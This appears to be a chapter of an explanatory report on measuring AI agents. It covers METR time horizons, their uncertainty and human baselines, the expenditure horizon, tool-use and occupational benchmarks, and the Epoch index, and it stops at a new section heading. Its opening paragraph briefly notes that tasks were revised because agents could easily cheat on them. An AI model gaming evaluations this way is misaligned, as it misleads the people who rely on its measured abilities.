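By the end of 2025 the best agents could do most of the tasks in the suite. METR released a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

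METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results, with the range of uncertainty that METR gave for each:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
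| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so the figures it has published since then differ somewhat from these.

The new tasks also changed the estimated rate of growth. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The doubling time also depends on how far back the line starts:

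| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period are nearly identical partly because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models instead of running them again. On both suites, growth has been faster in recent years. A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so some of the change between the suites reflects its choice of tasks rather than progress in AI.

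The larger suite soon became too easy as well. METR needs tasks that an agent often fails in order to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If an agent passed every task, its horizon could not be measured, because a longer horizon would always fit the results better. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as nearly saturated.

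In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The 80% horizon is easier to measure for such a model because it falls among shorter tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates it at four hours from METR's chart. If the model's 50% horizon is four to six times as long, as is usual, it would be between 16 and 24 hours, just beyond what the suite can measure reliably.

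### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also tested models on more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these.

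Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

A 40-hour horizon, or one working week, is well above the original trend. If o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached only about 13 hours by November 2026. But a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two that METR calculated in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. It therefore fits the faster growth of recent years and is not by itself a sign of further acceleration.

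The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but both news reports give the figure as four. Four months is closer to the rate that METR later calculated for models since 2023, and anyone who compares it with 3.6 months will wrongly conclude that the estimate has barely changed since the first paper.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, so it doesn't mean that an agent can work on its own for that long. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents look fewer things up, and they often write a whole program in one go where a person would write and test it in stages.

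An agent's chance of success on a particular task as long as its horizon can be far above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed two-hour task may therefore not help. Horizons can also be very different outside software, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

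METR bases task lengths on skilled professionals who don't know the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and readers often overlook this. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this unfamiliarity on a few repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and agents succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore count as a task of two and a half to nine hours, and an agent with a two-hour horizon would probably fail at it.

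The horizon is also not a forecast about jobs. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that it would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They wrote that AI could then automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carry over to real software work. Second Thoughts complains that many readers took this to mean AI could replace most workers within five years. METR says that even an agent with an eight-hour horizon couldn't automate all jobs, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score.

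The same simple extrapolation now gives a much earlier date. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours around the middle of 2027. Those hours would still be the time needed by a contractor who is new to the project and works alone from complete instructions.

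## How firm are the time-horizon figures?

The projection that agents will reach a month of work around the middle of 2027 is based on a level of about 40 hours in November 2026 and a growth rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If the true level were 20 hours, the date would be one doubling later, or 3.6 months. If growth fell back to the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the date would be about seven months later. The level and the rate need separate checks because many errors that would change the level a lot would hardly affect the rate.

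### Running out of hard tasks

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR draws task families at random from the suite, some more than once, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the agent's attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a different selection of similar tasks could easily have produced a very different figure.

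For earlier models, the uncertainty range usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. It widened with Claude Opus 4.5, as Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, describes in a note for METR (2026). METR first estimated that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. The larger task suite of January 2026 narrowed the range, but within weeks that suite was largely too easy for Opus 4.6 as well.

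The range has no upper limit when an agent fails too few tasks. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the tasks that take people 22 hours, and the suite has nothing longer. Under METR's logistic formula, its 50% horizon is 35 hours if the steepness b is 0.6, but 56 hours if b is 0.3. Only longer tasks could show which is right, and the January suite had none above 30 hours, so evaluators have to estimate the steepness mostly from the agent's results on shorter tasks.

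A better agent can get a shorter 50% horizon, as Alexander Barry shows in a research note for METR (2026). Barry took the results of Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes on them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

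METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single hard task could have moved the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14 and a half hours, to eight or 20 hours. When Barry left out the 34 tasks that METR has made public, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from four machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine because the model also does well on similar problems elsewhere.

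The 16-hour limit that METR set for reliable measurements in May 2026 looks generous, given how uncertain the 12-hour estimate already was.

The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update partly solve the problem, because a horizon of a working week now falls within the range of the data. But Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's full title that the abilities it covers "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon is probably better supported than any figure above 16 hours on the old suite, but the human times behind it are likely to be less certain.

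Adding ever longer tasks may also stop being worthwhile. A comment on the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most work that takes more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, so a horizon measured on self-contained tasks becomes less informative about practical effects.

### The people behind the human times

A time horizon also depends on how long METR's contractors took to complete the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers them too few and too similar to represent software engineers in general. HCAST, which supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute, drew on 140 people, recruited mainly through the professional network of METR's staff. The original study used 286 of their successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task.

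Witkin also objects that METR paid these people by the hour, so slower work earned more. METR offset this with a bonus for succeeding, worth half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and a bonus for being the fastest, worth the full rate times that average. For someone on $75 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, the bonuses would be $150 and $300. Taking an extra hour would earn another $75 but could lose the $300 bonus. Anyone with no chance of being the fastest would still have an incentive to work slowly.

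METR doesn't claim to have measured the average engineer. Kwa writes in a METR note that top engineers, such as staff at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors, and that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than 25%. Kwa thought it most important to apply one convention consistently. That is a fair defence of the comparison between models, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether "12 hours" means 12 hours for their own staff.

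The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. 80% of such figures fall within a factor of four of the true length.

This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. The suite has many more medium-length tasks than very long ones, so a task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task whose measured time was too long than a longer task whose measured time was too short. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much Opus 4.6's time horizon grew, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no errors. The correction is very uncertain and could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction.

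| How Barry calculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 hours |
| Without the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All four results lie within the published range of 5 to 66 hours. However, most of that range is above 12 hours, while most of the alternative methods Barry tried gave lower figures.

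METR ignores failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, which pushes the figures the other way. Suppose two people finish a task in four and six hours and a third gives up after ten. METR rates the task at 4.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successes, although the third person's experience suggests that it often takes longer. Kwa's reason is that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

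ErnestScribbler also calculated that if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about five hours or about 28. Nobody has shown that the contractors' times were off by that much, but with so few people per task, an error of that size is hard to rule out.

Witkin's last major objection is that models may have seen some solutions in training and remembered them, since about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Barry's results without those tasks suggest that this made little difference for most models.

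### Why the growth rate holds up better

Errors that affect all tasks alike don't change the growth rate. When ErnestScribbler varied the human task times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the ranges around individual horizons by 14%.

An error that grows with task length does not cancel, but it has little effect on the doubling time over the full period. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and Claude Opus 4.5's was 5 hours 20 minutes, a difference of about 13.2 doublings. If METR had rated the longest tasks at twice their true length, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon should be 2 hours 40 minutes, which would mean 12.2 doublings and a doubling time only 8% longer.

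The same error would greatly change the recent trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, nine months before Opus 4.5. The published figures imply 2.4 doublings between the two models, or one every 3.7 months. Halving the Opus 4.5 figure leaves 1.4 doublings, or one every 6.4 months, close to the old long-run rate. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR had timed people on few of the longest tasks, so a consistent error in its estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The long-run doubling time of six to seven months is therefore much firmer than the recent figures of three to four months.

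The error could also go the other way. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers some support from a different set of tasks, applying METR's method to 17 unusual machine-learning problems. The author couldn't afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need. Their estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold, and for the three tasks that the author also estimated, the models' figures were three to eight times higher. Scaling the models' estimates down to match the author's shortened the horizons by similar factors, but the doubling time only rose from 4.8 to 5.7 months. Because no human times were measured, this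 is weak evidence about how long the horizons are, but it suggests that rapid growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks or contractors.

Even a firm estimate of past growth doesn't determine future growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's January 2026 data. They fit the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding. Changing one assumption about how quickly growth speeds up moves the forecast from 2028 to 2050.

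### Are all doublings equal?

METR's chart gives every doubling of the time horizon the same height, so readers may treat each one as an equal gain in ability. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They used item-response theory, the theory of human testing from which METR borrowed its curve. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Applied to agents, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

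p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bθ)))

where a is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and b is a steepness that all the models share. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high θ, even if people finish it quickly.

Nguyen and Fithian then estimated how θ depends on human time. METR's formula assumes a straight line, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of several short pieces, and required only that it never fall as the time increases. They also let each task, and each family of similar tasks, be harder or easier than its length would suggest.

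The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. For AI, a typical 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder than a typical three-minute one. Raising a model's true horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. At any task length, a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success.

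Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just following quirks in the data by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. The spline predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' corrected horizons fell outside METR's published ranges. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch barely changes the recent figures.

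When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores and plotted them directly, the result almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. It was a closer match than their own corrected horizons. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to track ability well, even where the minutes it gives are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

They warn that the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If the curve flattens again for week-long tasks, a jump from 20 to 40 hours might require very little extra ability, and if it steepens, the same jump might require a lot. They also assume that METR's human times are correct, so their analysis doesn't answer Witkin's objections.

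### Dollars instead of hours

In July, METR (2026) proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The measure suits problems with a graded score, such as making a program faster, where each run gives more information than a pass or fail. It also counts the cost of running the agent and its experiments, which a time horizon leaves out.

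The definition assumes that agents do well on small budgets and then stall. METR explains this by supposing that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds them on a small budget, and after that, a second run mostly finds the same ones again. People start more slowly but keep making progress.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind all the improvements from the code and discussions, then scaled up the estimates because the model had underestimated the contributors'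 hours. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six AI models then tried to beat the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated every run that seemed to show progress. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when repeated, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1.5%, though the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of this gain came from changes worth keeping. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

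Switching from hours to dollars doesn't remove the dependence on human baselines. METR recalculated two of the horizons with a lower and a higher cost for human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 has the higher horizon. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR spent on the run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more. At least on this problem, the expenditure horizon is much more sensitive to errors in the human baseline than a time horizon.

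The results may also be a poor guide to current models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5. In a related contest with different rules, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists Fable 5 as closing 81.7% of the gap to its target, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These percentages don't convert into dollars, but they suggest that Fable 5 would get further than Opus 4.8 in METR's test too.

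If agents improve enough to keep progressing on large budgets at least as cheaply as people do, the two cost curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon to report. METR would then directly compare what agents and people spend on each further 1% gain.

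## How is breadth across tools and subjects measured?

Evaluators measure breadth by giving agents more tools, or by giving them work from more subjects. An agent can do most of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons with just a code editor and a terminal. An office assistant might need the email, calendar and payroll systems in one morning, and some knowledge of employment law.

### Why more tools make a task harder

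A tool call is a model's request to use a tool. It specifies the tool's name and inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email. The scaffold describes each available tool in the model's input. Current models rarely have trouble with a single call, but a task that needs many tools is harder in several ways.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has an agent grade the second homework of a programming course. The agent must find the submissions in an email inbox, download the attached programs and run them. It then enters a mark in Canvas, a course-management system, giving 10 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has to choose the right tools from dozens. It also has to chain them, because Canvas needs a student ID that is stored in a separate file. If the agent reads the wrong row of that file, it can give the mark to the wrong student without any later call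 returning an error. It also has to keep track of which submissions it has seen, because only each student's latest one counts.

All the models Li and colleagues tested sometimes made calls that a tool rejected, but the models that did so more often were not significantly less successful overall. An error message can help an agent by showing what the tool expects. Calling tools that don't exist probably does more harm, but the leading models rarely did it. Very long outputs, such as the full source of a web page, appeared in roughly 15 to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were logically simple.

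Scale AI's *Actions, Not Words* (2025) sorted the failures of 11 models on another set of tool tasks. Tool-use mistakes made up a third to a half of failures, depending on the model, and logic errors were rare. A common mistake was choosing the wrong tool from several similar ones, such as three search engines.

### Counting steps and tools

GAIA, a benchmark that Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to grade tasks by how many tools they need. It has 466 questions with short factual answers, such as the number of patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. GAIA sorts them into three levels, based on the steps and tools that the question writers used themselves:

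- Level 1 needs at most one tool and no more than about five steps.
- Level 2 needs several tools and roughly five to ten steps.
- Level 3 can need any number of tools and steps.

When GAIA came out, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%.

The levels assume that tasks with more steps are harder, but Li and colleagues found only partial support for this. They divided their own tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns agents took, where a turn is one round of reasoning and tool calls. Success was generally lower on longer tasks, but the longest group was not significantly harder than the middle one, and two of the strongest models did better on it. The researchers suspect that agents often fail by stopping before they have looked at everything relevant. That would also distort the grouping, because a hard task on which agents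 give up early would be counted as short.

GAIA only tests whether agents can find information. Much office work also involves changing records, which is harder to test because evaluators need realistic records and must reset them before every run. *The Tool Decathlon* introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools. Two-thirds of the tasks start with existing data, such as a course with dozens of students, and a script checks the final state of the records. Writing each task took a graduate student four to six hours.

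Toolathlon gets most of its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to applications. A small program called an MCP server offers an application's functions as tools that any compatible agent can call. MCP has made it much easier to test agents on real software, and several other benchmarks use it. Scale AI's *MCP Atlas* has 1,000 tasks across 36 servers and 220 tools. It adds 5 to 10 plausible but unnecessary tools to each task.

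In OSWorld 2.0, the agent sees screenshots of a computer and controls the mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use any program a person can, including those that have no ready-made tools.

These are high recent scores on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Size | Typical task | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | 1,000 tasks, 36 servers | 3 to 6 tool calls | 85.8% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
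| Toolathlon-Verified | 108 tasks, 32 applications | 20 to 26 turns | 80.6% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 47 applications | Dozens of calls | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 tasks | Up to 500 mouse and keyboard actions | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

The first two scores come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a document released with the model, and the last comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1. The AutomationBench score is from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On OSWorld 2.0, 41.7% is the share of tasks the agent completed in full. With partial credit, it scored 77.9%.

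Models scored much lower on both MCP benchmarks when the benchmarks came out. In September 2025 the best score on MCP Atlas was 44.5%, by GPT-5, and a month later the best on Toolathlon was 38.6%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gains since then are large but hard to state exactly, because the developers have revised both benchmarks. Scale AI, for example, changed the scoring model for MCP Atlas in April 2026 and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls.

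The number of applications in a benchmark is a poor measure of its difficulty. According to Li and colleagues, LiveMCPBench covers 70 servers, but Claude Sonnet 4 took only 5.6 turns per task on it, compared with 26.8 on Toolathlon. MCPUniverse has 11 applications, but 90% of its tasks use only one. An agent could score well on such a benchmark without being able to carry information from one application to another.

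Who chooses the applications also matters. In Toolathlon's main test, the evaluators connect the agent only to the applications that the task needs. The agent still sees 28 to 128 tools, but it doesn't have to work out which of the 32 applications are relevant. AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, leaves more of this choice to the agent. The agent gets a single instruction inside a simulated company and must search for the right functions, follow layers of company policy and ignore planted distractions.

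AutomationBench now distinguishes strong models better than Toolathlon does. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 scored 79.9% and 80.6% on Toolathlon in Anthropic's tests, but 17.0% and 26.0% on AutomationBench. Small gaps on Toolathlon can also come from how evaluators run the test. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 is more than three points above the public leaderboard's because 11 of the 324 leaderboard runs produced no result and counted as failures.

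### Time horizons outside software

Evaluators can also compare subjects by how long the tasks take people. In July 2025 METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applies its method to existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use, video and self-driving. METR reports that the time horizons follow similar exponential trends across domains but differ in absolute length.

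The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more in mathematics, science questions and programming. Their horizons for controlling a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Horizons in self-driving grew more slowly. Many of these benchmarks relied on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people, so these horizons are less certain than those on METR's own tasks, but this uncertainty is unlikely to explain a 40-fold gap.

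A 40-fold difference is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold difference is 6.6, so if horizons in both areas double every four months, computer use stays 21 to 27 months behind. A horizon measured on programming tasks could therefore badly mislead someone who wants an agent to operate old accounting software with no MCP server.

Averaging an agent's horizons across areas wouldn't help much. If its horizon is two hours in programming and two minutes in computer use, the arithmetic mean is 61 minutes and the geometric mean is about 15 minutes, and neither figure describes what the agent can do in either area.

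### Sampling occupations

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, takes its tasks from occupations across the US economy. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, it selected 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and are done mainly on a computer, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation, based on their own work. A task might call for a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet, usually with reference files attached.

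Other experts in the same occupation grade the results by comparing the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be as good as the professional's or better. This method works for subjects where no program could check the answer, but experts often disagree about quality. In OpenAI's study, two human graders agreed 71% of the time.

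Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA v2 on the 220 public tasks. It compares models' work and calculates Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the top rating in September 2026, at 1853, compared with 1723 for Claude Fable 5. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5.1 should win about 68% of comparisons between the two. The ratings are relative, so they don't measure whether either model does the work as well as a professional. Opus 5's rating fell from 1861 in Anthropic's July card to 1824 in September, presumably because Artificial Analysis had added new models or recalculated the ratings.

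The 220 tasks include only five per occupation, so a single task changes an occupation's score by 20 percentage points. The full set is enough for an overall result, but five tasks are too few to decide whether to trust an agent with nursing plans.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has the same problem to a greater degree. Its 122 public tasks come from 55 sub-industries, an average of just over two each. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, but two tasks per sub-industry are too few to show where it is weak. The Legal Agent Benchmark instead covers one field in depth, with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. At around 50 tasks per area, it could show that an agent handles one kind of law better than another, but it doesn't measure performance outside law.

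GDPval also leaves out most manual work, and its original version leaves out any task that requires a conversation with the client. A separate test has agents attempt longer freelance projects.

### What an average hides

Suppose that an evaluator tests two agents in five domains and both have a mean score of 70%:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 70% | 95% |
| Web research | 70% | 95% |
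| Bookkeeping | 70% | 90% |
| Scheduling | 70% | 40% |
| Contract law | 70% | 30% |
| **Mean** | 70% | 70% |
| **Minimum** | 70% | 30% |
| **Domains above 60%** | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Domains above 80%** | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Agent A has the higher minimum score and more domains above 60%, but B has more above 80%. A company that can give its scheduling and legal work to someone else should prefer B, which averages 93% in the other three domains. But if a job needs one successful step in every domain, and the steps are independent, A succeeds 17% of the time and B 10%.

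Toolathlon's first results include a real pair of this kind, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with similar overall scores of 30.6% and 29.9%. Li and colleagues also give scores for seven areas of work, including finance, research and e-commerce. Claude Sonnet 4's lowest was 25.9%, in business tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 12.1% in e-commerce. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 25% in all seven areas and GPT-5 in only four. With a threshold of 35%, GPT-5 passes in three areas and Claude Sonnet 4 in none.

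The minimum has a serious weakness too, because it depends heavily on chance. The percentages imply that Toolathlon has only 11 e-commerce tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-5's 12.1% is therefore four successes in 33 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4's 27.3% is nine. With so few tasks, even an agent that is equally good in every domain will usually look uneven. For example, if an agent has a 30% chance of success on every task and attempts ten independent tasks in each of seven domains, there is about a two in three chance that it scores 10% or less in at least one.

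A threshold is less sensitive to one bad result, but evaluators have to choose it, and both examples show that their choice can reverse the ranking. Publishing every domain score, with the number of tasks it is based on, avoids this problem.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. The method is similar to the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, but it estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it lets benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with model capability. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

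Few models have been tested on every benchmark, partly because old benchmarks saturate. The index lets Epoch compare two models that have no test in common, as long as results from other models link their tests. A model that does well on many hard benchmarks will have a high index, which makes the index useful for tracking progress over several years.

But the index gives little information about breadth. Two models with the same index have the same expected score on every benchmark. If one is much better at programming and the other at interpreting images, the method treats both differences as leftover error. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, so untested subjects have no effect on it. A rise from 150 to 155 could come from a small gain in every subject or a large gain in a few. The ability profiles that Zhou and colleagues built preserve this detail.

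Small differences on the index also mean little. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3, with a range of 153.5 to 163.9 that overlaps GPT-5's range of 147.3 to 156.3. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 161.6, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter on benchmark results. It was only 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Work that the tests leave out

A score for every subject would still only cover the subjects and conditions that someone has chosen to test. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for gaps from the point of view of a government office. They searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that meet these conditions:

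- The tasks form a process, in which later tasks need the results of earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic, and the mix of tasks matches the actual job.
- The work is specific to the public sector or subject to the same legal requirements.
- The results include the cost of running the agent.
- The results include a measure of fairness, such as whether the agent works equally well for different groups of people.

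No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight had linked tasks specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance, logistics and security. That leaves out most of what public offices do. The usual emphasis on decisions is also a problem, because officials spend much of their time on preparation and coordination. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and to MIDAS, an automated unemployment-benefits system in Michigan. Reviews of such failures often found that the designers had concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

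About 21% of the benchmarks reported cost and only 1.9% reported fairness. Fairness is partly about breadth, because an agent that processes applications well in English but badly in Arabic has the same problem as Agent B. MAPS, one of the few exceptions, tests agents in 11 languages.

A language model did most of the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain. Rystrøm and colleagues compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers. They argue that the main conclusion holds because people were generally stricter than the model, so the model would have overcounted good benchmarks. People were stricter about linked tasks, accepting 9% compared with the model's 27%. But they accepted 24% for public-sector relevance, compared with the model's 15%, so the model may have missed some suitable benchmarks. Those benchmarks would still have to report both cost and fairness to meet every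 condition, and the review found only one benchmark of any kind that reported both.

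## What happens when a goal is unclear or several people have a stake in it?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and nobody to consult. Ordinary work is often less tidy. An agent arranging a company's move to a new office could find itself in any of four situations:

- One person has a clear wish. The office manager wants 40 desks on the third floor by 12 June for under £8,000, and tells the agent so.
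- One person has an unclear wish. The manager writes "please sort out the move" and forgets to mention that the old lease ends in June.
- Several people each hold part of the information. The manager knows the budget, the IT team knows when the servers can be off, and the landlord knows when the lift is free.
- Several people want incompatible things. The heads of sales and finance both want the only room with a door.

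Evaluators have tested the first situation far more thoroughly than the last.

### A clear wish and a rulebook

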